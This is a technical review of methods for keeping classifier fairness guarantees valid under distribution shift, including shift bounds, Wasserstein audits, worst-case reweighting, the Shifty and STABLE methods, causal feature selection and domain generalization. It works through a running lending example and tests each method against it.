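This condition is linear in w, so the covariance argument applies. The lender can try different values of t until it finds the limit. If the variance is at most 0.18, group B's true positive rate can fall from 0.765 to 0.561 or rise to 0.890. The new region, where the rate is 0.5625, is therefore almost the worst case for a shift of its size. If both groups can shift, the gap can reach 0.33. Unlike the limit for demographic parity, these figures are valid only if the repayment rate at each grade stays the same.

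### Census records from fifty states

Chen and colleagues also derived a bound for label shift, under which true and false positive rates do not change. The change in a group's acceptance rate then equals the change in its outcome rate multiplied by the difference between its true and false positive rates. If label shift had caused group B's repayment rate to fall from 0.425 to 0.32, its acceptance rate would have fallen by 0.105 × 0.46 = 0.048 instead of 0.2. A more accurate classifier has a larger difference between the two rates, so label shift can affect its demographic parity more.

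In 2022, Chen and colleagues compared the bounds with real shifts in about 1.6 million American census records from 2014 to 2018. The classifiers used ten features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with separate thresholds for men and women. In one set of comparisons, they trained a model on one state and evaluated it on another in the same year. In the other, they trained it on a state's 2014 data and evaluated it on that state's 2018 data.

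Chen and colleagues used a test that scores how much each variable has shifted between two samples to find out which kind of shift had occurred. Between states, race scored 0.255, sex and weekly working hours 0.036 each, and class of worker 0.027, while the income label scored only 0.0001. Between years, the income label scored 0.1 and every other variable less than 0.01. They therefore treated differences between states as covariate shift and changes over time as label shift. The shift in the income label over time is unsurprising, because wages rose while the threshold stayed at $50,000. But rising wages also change which kinds of people earn more than that, so label shift only approximates the change over time.

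Between states, the bound for equal opportunity was above the actual gap and was tightest for accurate classifiers. The bound for demographic parity was useful only for some combinations of thresholds. One reason may be that the weights reflected shifts in all ten features, including shifts that hardly affected the predictions. For changes over time, the label-shift bound overestimated the change in demographic parity but had the right order of magnitude.

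Both the test and the bounds needed data from the target, and the test also needed people's incomes. The study is therefore evidence that the bounds can be informative once someone has measured the shift, but a developer without target data could not have calculated them.

### Wasserstein audits

A limit on density ratios cannot cover a target with new kinds of people, such as applicants with grade 4, because their ratio is infinite. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, instead limit how far people's features can move. Their audit considers every population Q within a Wasserstein distance δ of the data, and certifies a classifier at level ε if

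max over Q of |fairness gap under Q| ≤ ε

Here the distance is the qth root of the average qth power of how far each person moves. Nobody's group or true outcome can change.

Under this rule, each group keeps its overall outcome rate in every population that the audit considers, however large δ is. In the lender's new region, group B's repayment rate is 0.32 instead of 0.425, so an audit of equal opportunity never includes that region, even though covariate shift permits it. An audit of demographic parity can include the region's mix of grades, because demographic parity does not depend on outcomes. The rule also lets a repayer move from grade 2 to grade 1 and still repay. This changes the repayment rates at both grades, so the audit includes populations that covariate shift rules out.

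The worst case is easy to calculate because the gap changes only when someone crosses the decision boundary. To widen the gap, an adversary moves people in one group from rejected to accepted and people in the other from accepted to rejected. Each crossing uses up budget equal to the qth power of the person's distance to the boundary, and it changes the group's rate by one divided by the size of the group. The algorithm sorts people by how much their crossing would change the gap per unit of budget, then moves them in that order until the budget runs out. The slow step is finding the distances, which have a simple formula for linear classifiers but require an iterative search for neural networks.

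Suppose the lender's two groups are equally large, q is 1 and adjacent grades are one unit apart. The new region differs from the source by 0.175 units per applicant, because 15% of group B moved from grade 3 to grade 2 and 20% from grade 2 to grade 1. An adversary allowed the same distance could move 17.5% of all applicants across the cutoff and produce a gap of 0.35. The true gap is only 0.2 because the moves from grade 3 to grade 2 do not affect acceptances.

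Small groups are harder to certify, since each crossing changes their rate more. If nobody can move farther than δ, the gap can grow by at most the share of people within δ of the boundary, divided by the smaller group's share of the population. With 2% of people that close and a minority of 10%, the audit has to allow for an increase of 0.2. (For equal opportunity, the relevant shares are those of each group's repayers.)

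Ehyaei and colleagues also prove a guarantee for finite samples. If the sample is large enough and δ exceeds a constant divided by √n, then with high probability the audit's worst-case gap is at least as large as the true gap in the population that supplied the data. Halving this minimum δ takes four times as much data. If δ had to be large enough for the set to contain the true population, halving it could take about 1,000 times as much data with ten features. To cover a shift as well, the user has to add the size of the shift to δ.

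The experiments test only the part about sampling. Ehyaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 records from each of eight datasets and found that the measured gaps varied widely even for the same classifier. On applications for home equity credit, they then trained 10,000 classifiers on separate draws and audited each with δ = 0.01. The worst-case gap usually exceeded the gap on the full dataset, as the theory predicts. But the samples came from that full dataset, so the experiments do not test whether an audit would cover a new region or a later year.

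### Who can know the size of the shift?

Chen and colleagues take the limit on the shift as given, and Ehyaei and colleagues assume that the deployment population lies within δ. Methods that train a classifier against a set of possible targets require the same choice.

The bound for demographic parity is useful only before a lender has a target sample, when it cannot measure the variance of the weights. Once it has a sample, it could measure that variance, but it would no longer need the bound because it could count acceptances directly. A lender that already operates in several regions could calculate the variances between them and use the largest as its limit. This is probably the best available way to set the limit, but it fails if the next region is more unusual than the earlier ones.

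Some kinds of shift are limited by definition. A group's share of the population must lie between 0 and 1, so Taturyan and colleagues can cover every possible share without knowing anything about the target. They argue that this structure keeps their guarantee from being vacuous, unlike guarantees over more general sets of populations. For instance, if two groups are equally large, a set defined by how many records differ would have to let half of them change to include a population with only one group. That set would also include populations in which everyone in group B had been replaced by people with any features at all. However, the structured guarantee is easy to give because it covers only changes in group size, which don't affect a fixed classifier's gap.

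Chen and colleagues suggest deriving limits from models of how people behave and of outside pressures such as economic trends. They also think fairness guarantees should come with bounds on their robustness, much as measurements come with error bars. A lender could do this without choosing a limit, by reporting how large a shift its classifier can withstand. If it tolerates a gap of 0.1 and either group may move, the largest safe variance is 0.01, about one eighteenth of group B's variance in the new region. But few people could say whether the variance in a new region will exceed 0.01. They would have to judge whether either group's acceptance rate might change by more than five percentage points, which is hardly easier than answering the original question about the gap.

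## Training for the worst case over a set of possible targets

The bound of Chen and colleagues applies to a classifier that already exists. A developer who has no target data can also choose the uncertainty set first, then train a classifier to be fair on every population in it. Most methods of this kind approximate the problem

min over h, max over Q in the set, of the loss of h on Q,
subject to fairness gap of h on Q ≤ τ for every Q in the set

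where h is the classifier and each Q is a possible target population. In the game of Rezaei and colleagues, the adversary chose only the outcomes for a known population, but here it chooses the population. The loss and the constraint have separate worst cases, because the population on which a classifier makes the most mistakes may not be the one on which it is least fair. Some methods search for only one of them.

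### Reweighting the training sample

In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) let the adversary give the n training records any non-negative weights that add up to 1. They had found that an existing fair classifier for the COMPAS data had a demographic parity gap of at most 0.02 on the training sample but at least 0.2 on a reweighted version of it, even though each feature, taken separately, had almost the same distribution in both.

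The full set of weights is too large to allow a useful classifier, because the adversary can build the two-person populations from Lechner and colleagues' proof, which have a gap of 1. Mandal and colleagues therefore allow randomized classifiers, which accept each applicant with some probability. But if the gap may not exceed 0.1, any two applicants from different groups must have acceptance probabilities within 0.1 of each other, so an applicant's chance of getting a loan can depend only slightly on their features.

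In their tests, Mandal and colleagues limited each weight to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times its normal value and kept each group's total weight fixed. Less extreme classifiers can survive under this limit. If a group's acceptance rate is β, the adversary can change it by at most

ε · min(β, 1 − β)

To raise an acceptance rate that is below one half, the adversary multiplies every accepted person's weight by 1 + ε and takes the extra weight from the people the classifier rejects. Above one half, the rejected people's weights reach their lower limit first. The lender accepts half of each group in the source, so the adversary can raise one group's rate by ε/2 and lower the other's by ε/2, creating a gap of ε.

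Suppose the lender wants to keep the gap within 0.1 for every allowed reweighting. The table shows the most accurate rule based on grade and group, assuming the groups are the same size and accuracy is measured in the source.

| Largest change in any weight | Most accurate rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Accept all of grade 3 | 72.5% |
| 40% | Accept half of grade 3 at random | 65.0% |
| 60% | Accept a third of grade 3 at random | 62.5% |
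| No limit | Accept a tenth of grade 3 at random | 59.0% |

Rejecting everyone gives an accuracy of 57.5%. Protecting against changes of 20% does not reduce accuracy, because half of the grade 2 applicants repay and the lender can therefore reject grade 2 applicants without making more mistakes. However, a 20% limit does not cover the new region, where group B's weights are 1.4, 0.8 and 0.4 and the gap would be 0.15. Covering that region requires a 60% limit, which lowers accuracy by ten percentage points.

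The training algorithm of Mandal and colleagues has two nested games. In the outer game, the adversary shifts weight towards records that the current classifier gets wrong, and the learner responds with a new fair classifier. In the inner game, the adversary looks for the weights that produce the largest gap between the groups' acceptance rates, and the learner is penalised for that gap. Finding these weights is hard because each acceptance rate is a ratio with weights in both the numerator and the denominator. Fixing each group's total weight turns the problem into a linear program, so the algorithm tries a grid of possible totals and solves one program for each. The final classifier picks at random among the classifiers from all rounds.

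Mandal and colleagues proved that the gap is then at most twice the chosen tolerance for every weighting, and that the loss is close to the lowest a fair classifier can achieve. The guarantee covers only reweightings of the training sample, so it does not cover applicants with grade 4. But it holds even without covariate shift, because a repayer and a defaulter with the same grade can receive different weights.

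The proof requires about 36n/ε² rounds of the inner game, where ε is now the tolerance. With 1,300 training records and a tolerance of 0.1, that is more than four million rounds. The 2020 experiments used five rounds for demographic parity and ten for equalized odds, so the guarantee does not apply to the classifiers tested. Stopping early may have kept those classifiers useful, because the training procedure, as described, did not limit individual weights.

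On four datasets of about 2,000 records each, the worst-case gap of these classifiers in most cases grew more slowly than that of existing fair classifiers as the limit on the weights increased. Their accuracy on unweighted test data was up to 5–10% lower. The formula for the largest change may partly explain the lower accuracy. For demographic parity, the gap of a deterministic classifier grows slowly only if the classifier accepts few people or nearly everyone in each group, and the gap of a randomized classifier grows slowly only if its acceptance probabilities are close together. Either condition brings the classifier closer to a constant one.

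### Worst-case weights with and without target data

Du and Wu developed one algorithm for users who have an unlabelled target sample and another for users who have none, so their 2021 study directly tests how much the sample helps. With a sample, the set contains all weights within a range around the estimated ones. Without one, the algorithm sorts the training records into 300 clusters of similar people and assumes that everyone in a cluster had the same chance of selection. The set then contains all lists of 300 cluster weights within a distance ρ of equal weighting.

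Both algorithms alternate between two steps. A linear program finds the weights in the set that give the current classifier the highest loss. Each algorithm then updates the classifier to reduce the weighted loss plus the covariance penalty for unfairness. The table shows accuracy and the demographic parity gap in the target.

| | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | Dutch census: accuracy | Dutch census: gap |
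|---|---|---|---|---|
| With unlabelled target data | 78.2% | 0.042 | 69.1% | 0.041 |
| Without target data | 76.8% | 0.024 | 67.6% | 0.037 |

The target sample improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points but did not improve fairness. This is less surprising given that each dataset had only one artificial shift, and a moderate one. On Adult, for instance, the correct weights for people with less and more education differed by a factor of 2.3. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a classifier with 76.8% accuracy is not much more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which would be about 75% accurate and have no gap.

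Du and Wu's formulation does not guarantee fairness for every population in the set, although they write that it does. The algorithm searches for the weights that maximize the loss and checks fairness only under those weights. The adversary that chooses them must also satisfy the fairness constraint, so it can only choose weights under which the current classifier is already fair. Suppose the lender tolerates a gap of 0.05, and its rule has a gap of 0.2 under the weights for the new region. The adversary could not choose those weights, so training would never correct the gap.

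The results for different values of ρ fit this reading. When Du and Wu raised ρ from 0.2 to 0.6 on Adult, which enlarges the set, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 77.2% and the gap rose from 0.011 to 0.036. If training protected fairness across the whole set, a larger set should reduce the gap and lower accuracy. Du and Wu attribute the better accuracy to a larger set being more likely to contain the target. Even so, this version also needs weights in its fairness constraint. Without them, the gaps were 0.096 on Adult and 0.097 on the Dutch census.

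### Refusing to return a classifier

In *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Giguere and colleagues consider a much smaller set of possible targets. The user names a demographic attribute, such as race or place of residence, and only the shares of its values may change. Everything else about people with a given value stays the same. The user specifies either the new shares or an interval for each. This attribute can differ from the one that defines the groups in the fairness criterion.

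Such a shift is not always covariate shift. If rural applicants repay less often than urban ones with the same grade, and the classifier does not use place of residence, a rise in the rural share also lowers the repayment rate at each grade. The method, called Shifty, covers this case but not a change in the distribution of grades among rural applicants.

Shifty divides the labelled data into two parts. On the first part it trains a candidate classifier, with a penalty for unfairness under the least favourable shares. On the second part it tests the candidate as follows:

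1. Weight each record by how much the share of its subgroup would change, counting only people to whom the criterion applies, such as those who repay.
2. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the unfairness, based on Student's t-test.
3. Search the allowed intervals for the shares that make this bound largest.
4. Return the classifier if the largest bound is within the tolerance. Otherwise report that there is no solution.

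If the true shares lie within the intervals, the probability of returning an unfair classifier is at most δ, which the user chooses. This holds however the candidate was trained, because the test uses separate data. With the bound based on the t-test, the stated confidence is only approximate, because that bound is exact only for normally distributed quantities and weighted yes-or-no decisions are not normally distributed.

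For example, suppose the lender accepts 60% of group B's urban applicants and 20% of its rural ones. Rural applicants make up a quarter of the group in the source. If the rural share is q, the group's acceptance rate is 0.6 − 0.4q. Group A's rate stays at 0.5, and the lender tolerates a gap of 0.1. If the lender expects q to lie between 0.2 and 0.4, the largest gap is 0.06. With 500 test records from each group, a 95% upper bound on that gap is about 0.11, so the lender gets no solution. With 1,000 from each group, the bound is about 0.096, and the same classifier passes. If q could be as high as 0.8, the gap could reach 0.22, and more data would not help this classifier pass. In the new region, q is 0.75.

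In 2022, Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult dataset and on data about Brazilian university students' entrance exams and later grades. They report that earlier methods sometimes violated their guarantees after a shift, while Shifty did not. Shifty rarely failed to find a solution and, given enough data, lost no accuracy.

*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) found that Shifty, even when given the exact test distribution, produced less fair classifiers than a method that changes the training data and then trains a new model. Shifty's classifiers were also no more accurate. The paper attributes this to Shifty only selecting among models already trained on the original data. That is true of the version it tested, which took its candidate models from another algorithm, but the version by Giguere and colleagues accounts for the possible shifts when training its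 candidates.

### An acceptance rate that does not depend on group sizes

Taturyan and colleagues use an even narrower set, in which only the sizes of the groups being compared may change. If R(π) is a classifier's overall acceptance rate when one group makes up a share π of the population, their method, STABLE, requires

average over π of (R(π) − t)² ≤ δ

where t is a target acceptance rate, by default the average prediction of an unconstrained model. The left side equals

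gap² · variance of π + (average of R(π) − t)²

so the constraint limits both the demographic parity gap and the distance from t. A version for equal opportunity varies the share of each group among people with a positive outcome.

The algorithm reweights the training data to 30 group compositions, fits a logistic regression to each, and looks for the best weighted average of the 30 models. This last step is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard software solves reliably. The guarantee holds for all compositions in the chosen range at once. For shares from 2% to 98% and a tolerated gap of 0.01, the acceptance rate stays within 0.008 of t, apart from an error that shrinks as the data grow.

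In 2026 Taturyan and colleagues trained classifiers on California census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested them on 11 other states with different racial compositions. They set a tolerance of one percentage point for every constrained method. The gaps in the table are averages over the states, and the last column gives the largest distance from t in any state.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) | Largest distance from t (points) |
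|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 75.1% | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| Constraint on California data only | 76.0% | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Adjustment after training | 75.3% | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 | 40.3 |

Only Shifty kept the gap within one point, apparently by predicting a low income for almost everyone. STABLE's gap was five times the tolerance because the states differ in more than racial composition, so the real shift was outside its set. STABLE was the most accurate method and stayed closest to t, but the last column favours it because the other methods do not try to stay close to t.

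It is debatable whether fairness should include a target rate, since a lender could reasonably accept fewer people in a poorer region. But a target does prevent a classifier from reaching parity by treating both groups badly. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026), which extends the approach to ranked lists, adds a target because equally poor rankings also satisfy parity.

With smaller datasets, Shifty's accuracy was close to 50% on COMPAS and up to 30 points below that of an unconstrained model on Adult. It returned no solution for up to half of the random seeds. These results differ from those of Giguere and colleagues, probably in part because the tolerances were strict. With 1,000 test records from each group, a classifier that accepts half of each group has a measured gap of zero, but the 95% upper bound on its true gap is about 0.037. To bring the bound down to 0.01, it would have to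 accept fewer than 2% or more than 98% of each group.

### Perturbing the model instead of the data

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, do not describe possible target populations at all. They start from the fact that the gap in average scores between two groups satisfies

gap in target ≤ gap in source + Δ₀ + Δ₁

where Δ₀ and Δ₁ are the changes in each group's average score. The user cannot calculate these changes without target data. The method therefore keeps the source data and changes the parameters of the neural network instead. For each group, it finds the change of size at most ρ that raises the group's average score the most. Training minimizes

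classification loss + λ · (gap in source + largest rise for group 0 + largest rise for group 1)

A linear approximation gives the worst parameter change directly from the gradient of the group's average score, so each training step takes about as much computation as two ordinary steps.

The replacement relies on a theorem that, for a given shift, some change in the parameters has the same effect on the average loss. The proof uses a linear approximation, so it needs a small shift and a smooth model. It also needs the gradient of the loss to be non-zero, a condition that Jiang and colleagues say is easily satisfied for models that are "not well-trained". The gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss, so the argument fails there. Even where the theorem holds, it matches only the average loss, and many different changes to a network's parameters would produce the same average.

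If the scores equal the repayment rates, group B's average score falls from 0.425 to 0.32 in the new region. In a logistic regression on the grade, lowering the intercept by 0.6 reduces the average score on the source data by the same amount. The acceptance rates still differ, because the changed model accepts only grade 3, a quarter of the group, while the original model accepts 30% of the group in the new region.

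More seriously, the shift can have a large effect even when the penalty is small. Suppose the three grades have log-odds of −5, 5 and 15, so that the scores are close to 0, 1 and 1. Changing the intercept by 0.6 now alters group B's average score by less than 0.01, but the move to the new region still lowers it by 0.2. The intercept change would have to be about ten times as large to produce the same fall. The value of ρ that covers a given shift therefore depends on the model, and training can reduce the penalty by making scores more extreme, which does not protect against people moving between grades.

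The method still did well in several of the 2023 tests. In the mildest of three artificial shifts on Adult, its demographic parity gap was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for a network with an ordinary parity penalty, though its accuracy was lower, at 78.8% compared with 80.6%. In the strongest shift, its gap rose to 1.8 points, larger than the 1.3 points for a method that trains a second network to detect group membership. For income predictions trained on Michigan and tested on California, the gaps were 1.4 points for the new method, 2.9 for the ordinary penalty and 1.0 for the method with a second network, which was about a point less accurate. Jiang and colleagues also found that increasing ρ did not always make the classifier fairer. They say this is because real shifts differ from the worst change of parameters and because the algorithm finds that change only approximately.

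Wang and colleagues, in *How Robust is Your Fairness?* (2022), also work with the shape of the loss around the trained parameters. Their method, Curvature Matching, trains the network so that the loss has similar curvature for both groups, which should make a shift harm both about equally. They report fairer results under unseen shifts than existing methods, with no larger drop in accuracy. Equal sensitivity helps less when only one group changes, as in the lender's new region, because the other group has no matching change to offset it.

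### The price of a larger set

Enlarging the set cannot raise the accuracy of the best classifier that is fair on all of it. How much accuracy is lost depends on which populations the set contains as well as on its size. Suppose two groups are equally large and the lender wants to allow for any group share between 10% and 90%. Taturyan and colleagues calculate that a set defined by Kullback-Leibler divergence needs a radius of 0.37 to include those populations. That set also contains every population that results from deleting up to 31% of the people. The adversary could therefore remove all of group B's applicants with grades 2 and 3, who make up 25% of all applicants, and the lender's rule would then accept nobody in group B and half of group A. A classifier that is fair on the whole set must be fair on this population too, even if the lender is concerned only about group shares.

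A small set of targets can also rule out every useful classifier. Asiaee and Aryan showed that under label shift, apart from degenerate cases, only a trivial classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly for two different sets of outcome rates. If only group B's repayment rate changes, for example, its acceptance rate changes too unless the classifier accepts repayers and defaulters equally often. A tolerance above zero would allow some informative classifiers.

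The methods behave differently when the set of targets is too demanding. STABLE adds two constant classifiers to its collection, one that accepts everyone and one that accepts nobody, so it can always meet the constraint by accepting a share t of people at random. The method of Mandal and colleagues also moves towards accepting people at random. Shifty reports that it has no solution, which is more useful to a lender, provided the lender does not then use an untested classifier. But Shifty can also return a nearly constant classifier, so a user should compare the accuracy of any result with that of a constant classifier.

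Even a modest unlabelled sample from the new region would help the lender more than training against a larger set of possible targets. If the lender knew the mix of grades there, it could accept everyone with grade 3 and a quarter of group B's applicants with grade 2. The gap in that region would be 0.1, as required, and 73% of the lender's decisions would be correct, the most any rule based on grade can achieve. The rule that guards against every change of up to 60% in the weights is correct for 66% of the same applicants.

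## Relations that stay the same across populations

Methods that train for the worst case need a limit on the size of the shift, and a generous limit lowers accuracy. Other methods assume that some relation, such as the one between certain features and the outcome, is the same in every population, while everything else may change by any amount. The developer has to find out which relations are stable, either by using knowledge of causes or by comparing several source domains.

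### Choosing features from a causal graph

*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* takes the first route. The developer draws a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. An extra variable C is 0 in the source and 1 in the target, and an arrow from C marks something the developer expects to differ between them. The method then looks for a set of features S, which may include the group A, that meets two conditions. The first concerns accuracy:

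Y ⊥ C | S

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among people with the same values of S, the outcome must be equally likely in both populations, which is covariate shift for the chosen features only. The second condition concerns fairness and depends on the criterion:

- Demographic parity: S ⊥ C | A
- Equal opportunity: S ⊥ C | A, Y = 1
- Equalized odds: S ⊥ C | A, Y

If the last of these relations holds, people in the same group with the same outcome have the same distribution of the chosen features in both populations, so the equalized odds constraint needs no weights.

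The paper's main example is a flu test. Y is whether a person has flu, A is their age group, R is their exposure to the virus and T is their temperature. Age influences exposure, age and exposure influence flu, and all three influence temperature. Clinics differ in the share of children they see (C → A) and in how well they measure temperature (C → T).

To check the conditions, the developer traces every path between C and the variable in question. A path is closed if we fix the value of a variable on it, except a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head. If the path contains a variable of that kind, it is closed unless we fix that variable or something it influences.

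The set S = {A, R} meets both conditions. The first holds because the path C → A → Y is closed when we fix A, and the path C → T ← Y is closed because its arrows meet at T, which we do not fix. For equalized odds, we fix age group and flu status. Exposure then cannot differ between clinics, because every path from C to R either runs through A or has arrows that meet at T. Adding temperature to S breaks both conditions, because there is an arrow from C directly to T.

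The algorithm ranks all feature sets by their error on the source and picks the best one that meets both conditions. It then trains an ordinary fair classifier on those features. If no set qualifies, it reports that there is no solution.

### Which shifts the two conditions allow

Together, the conditions are stricter than they look. Suppose S includes the group. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a positive outcome for someone with features x in group a are

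[P(x | Y = 1, a) / P(x | Y = 0, a)] × [P(Y = 1 | a) / P(Y = 0 | a)]

The accuracy condition fixes these odds, and the equalized odds condition fixes the first factor, so the second factor, the group's overall outcome rate, cannot change. Neither can the distribution of the chosen features within the group. Only the group sizes and the unused features can change. The same holds for the other two criteria, provided everyone has some chance of a positive outcome.

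The method therefore works by avoiding features that shift. As stated in the paper, it does not cover shifts in direct causes of the outcome, and the lender's new region is such a case. The credit grade fails the fairness condition, and group membership alone fails the accuracy condition because group B's repayment rate has fallen, so the lender would get no solution. In the paper's own credit example, only the share of women among applicants changes.

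An unlabelled target sample is still useful here because the paper's method weights the loss by the density ratio of S. If S includes the group, this ratio depends only on the group sizes, so the only target data needed is a count of each group.

Without any target data, the method trains on the source as it is. The paper states that the resulting classifier has the lowest worst-case error of any fair classifier over all targets that meet the conditions. To prove this, it constructs a target in which the unused features are pure noise, so that no other classifier gains by using them. But the proof compares the other classifier's error in that target with the chosen classifier's error on the source, which is enough only if the chosen classifier's error is the same in every target. Suppose 90% of the source is group A, and parity requires ten extra errors per 100 applicants in A, or ten in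 B, or five in each. Training on the source puts all the extra errors in B, where they add only one error per 100 applicants overall. In a target made up almost entirely of group B, they add nearly ten, whereas the even split never adds more than five.

In simulations of the flu example, leaving out temperature kept the classifier accurate under large shifts but made it less fair, until the researchers added an equalized odds constraint. Under small shifts, leaving out temperature made the classifier less accurate, because temperature is a useful symptom.

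The version published in 2021 also used hospital records of about 24,000 patients to predict acute kidney injury. The researchers removed half the women from the source data, which lowered the share of women from 40% to 25%, and deleted the result of one blood test from half the target records. The method left that test out. Adding the fairness constraint then cut the largest equalized odds violation by 47%, while the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy for rare outcomes, fell by 0.8%. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. They introduced exactly the changes that their graph allowed for, and in practice nobody can check most of the conditions without outcome data from the target population.

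### Bounds from several source domains

A developer with data from several hospitals or regions can look for stable relations without a causal graph. Training on several domains for use in one that nobody has sampled is called domain generalization. Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2023) proved bounds for this setting in *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization*.

They measure unfairness as the gap between two groups' average scores among people with a positive outcome, plus the same gap among people with a negative one. Let Z be the representation that an encoder computes from the features X, and let d be the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. Then

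target unfairness ≤ average source unfairness
+ √2 · minᵢ Σ d(P_trg(X | y, a), Pᵢ(X | y, a))
+ √2 · maxᵢⱼ Σ d(Pᵢ(Z | y, a), Pⱼ(Z | y, a))

where i and j are source domains and the sums run over both outcomes and both groups. The second term is the distance from the target to the nearest source. Training cannot reduce it, and nobody can calculate it without target data. The third term is the largest difference between two sources after encoding. The bound for prediction error has the same three parts, with distributions of features and outcomes together.

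When the lender's original region is the only source, the first and third terms of the bound are zero. The distance between the two regions is 0.22 for group B's repayers and 0.14 for its defaulters, so the bound is 0.51. The actual unfairness, measured as the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, is 0.33.

Pham and colleagues conclude that an encoder should make P(Z | Y, A) the same in every source. The bound alone is a weak argument for this, because a classifier that is fair in every source is fair in the nearest one, so its unfairness in the target is at most the second term, whether or not the representations match. The third term appears only because the bound starts from the average over all the sources.

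Their result on mixtures is a better argument. If P(Z | Y, A) is the same in all sources, a classifier is exactly as fair in any mixture of them as in each one. Without this condition, a classifier that is fair in every source can be unfair in a mixture. Suppose a lender accepts 80% of the applicants who would repay from each group in one region, and 40% from each group in another. Group A makes up 80% of these applicants in the first region and 20% in the second. In an equal mixture of the two, the true positive rate is 0.72 for group A and 0.48 for group B. Matching prevents this gap by making the rates equal across regions as well as across groups.

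Many earlier methods match P(Z) across domains without regard to outcomes. Pham and colleagues proved that this forces errors when outcome rates differ between domains. But their lower bound on the errors is tiny because it involves a fourth power. The bound is about one error in 100,000 when the repayment rate is 0.425 in one source and 0.32 in the target.

Under covariate shift, matching within each group and outcome can require discarding a feature entirely. If the lender had labelled data from both the original and new regions, the only representation of the grade that met the requirement for group B would ignore the grade. The grades of repayers and defaulters have changed in different ways, and no other encoding cancels both changes.

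The method suits shifts that change how the same people appear in the data. First, image-translation networks learn to make an X-ray from one domain look as if it came from another, for a given outcome and for a given combination of outcome and group. Then the encoder learns to give an X-ray and its translations nearly the same representation, while a classifier minimizes its errors plus a penalty for unfairness.

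Pham and colleagues tested it in 2023 on chest X-rays. For heart enlargement, the domains were four age bands and the groups were men and women. They trained on three bands and tested on the fourth. The method achieved a better trade-off between error and equalized odds than the other methods, which also had a fairness penalty. For fluid in the lungs, they created domains by rotating the images. The age test is more demanding because an X-ray of a 30-year-old has no single correct version at 70, whereas a rotated image shows the same patient and so has a correct translation.

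### Synthetic domains

In *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) create additional domains with a method called FEDORA. Three encoders divide an image into content, style and a sensitive factor that reflects the group, and a decoder rebuilds the image from these parts. To make a new example, the method keeps the content and the outcome label, draws the style and sensitive factor at random, and decodes the result. A small classifier predicts the new example's group from its sensitive factor.

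The final classifier has to predict the outcome, make similar predictions for a real image and its synthetic version, and keep the demographic parity gap small on both real and synthetic images. The weights on the last two requirements increase as long as the classifier violates them.

Zhao and colleagues assume that P(Y | X, A) is the same in all domains, which is covariate shift with the group included among the covariates. They also allow the correlation between group and outcome to change. Both can hold at once. In the lender's new region, for example, group B's repayment rate falls because its grades change.

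The synthetic domains would not prepare a classifier for that region. The method draws the sensitive factor independently of the content, so each group has the same mix of content in the synthetic data. If the credit grade is content, a classifier that uses only the grade has no gap between groups on synthetic applicants, however large its gap is where group B has more applicants with grade 1. Keeping the label also assumes that a person's outcome would be the same if they belonged to the other group. That assumption is reasonable when the task is to predict whether a photograph was taken indoors, as in one of the paper's tests, but less so for loans.

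Their fairness bound resembles that of Pham and colleagues, but its third term measures the distance between the sources' original data. Training cannot change this distance, so the bound does not explain why the method should work.

More recent methods use other generators. In *Fair Domain Generalization*, Lian, Hu and colleagues mention FADE, a 2024 method that uses a diffusion model (a network that produces data by gradually removing noise). They note that it was tested only on synthetic and tabular data.

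Lian and colleagues also criticize the bound of Pham and colleagues because it compares only average scores. If all of group A's repayers score 0.6, while half of group B's score 0.2 and half score 1, the averages are equal, but a cutoff of 0.5 accepts all of group A's repayers and only half of group B's. Lian and colleagues instead penalize any statistical dependence of the representation on the domain among people with the same outcome, and on the group among people with the same outcome and domain.

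Their tests, published in 2026, included recognizing facial expressions in photographs. The domains were bands of perceived age, and the groups were defined by perceived race. The source domains covered people who looked 30 or older, and the target domain was a younger age band.

| Training method | Target accuracy | Equalized odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.8% | 15.0 |
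| Fairness penalty only | 59.4% | 14.8 |
| Domain penalty only | 69.8% | 15.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 65.8% | 10.2 |
| Pham and colleagues | 65.6% | 9.8 |
| Lian and colleagues, both penalties | 68.9% | 8.4 |

Either penalty alone left the gap almost unchanged, but the two together nearly halved it. This is good evidence that fairness learned on the source populations does not transfer to the target without further measures. The figures are probably optimistic, though, because Lian and colleagues appear to have chosen the balance between accuracy and fairness using results from the target population, which a developer with an unseen target would not have.

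### Filtering out what varies

Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, test directly which features behave the same way in every source domain. In a linear model, their filter looks for features that meet two requirements:

1. The average product of each feature with the outcome is the same in all source domains.
2. The average product of each pair of features is the same in all source domains.

Least-squares coefficients depend only on these averages, so a set of features that passes would give the same linear rule in each domain. The method chooses the passing set that predicts best.

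This approach explicitly assumes a diversity condition, which is that the sources reveal what can vary across domains. Any set of features that would fail the two tests across all possible domains, including the target, must already fail them among the sources. Differences between the sources are therefore an advantage, because they help expose unreliable features.

Under this condition and some technical ones, Li and Zhang proved that in any domain the method's squared error exceeds that of the best stable linear rule by an amount of order

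s · log p / N + 1 / √N

where N is the total number of training records, p is the number of features and s is the number that the best rule uses. No method restricted to stable features can improve on this rate in the worst case. Having many irrelevant features costs little, because p enters only through its logarithm.

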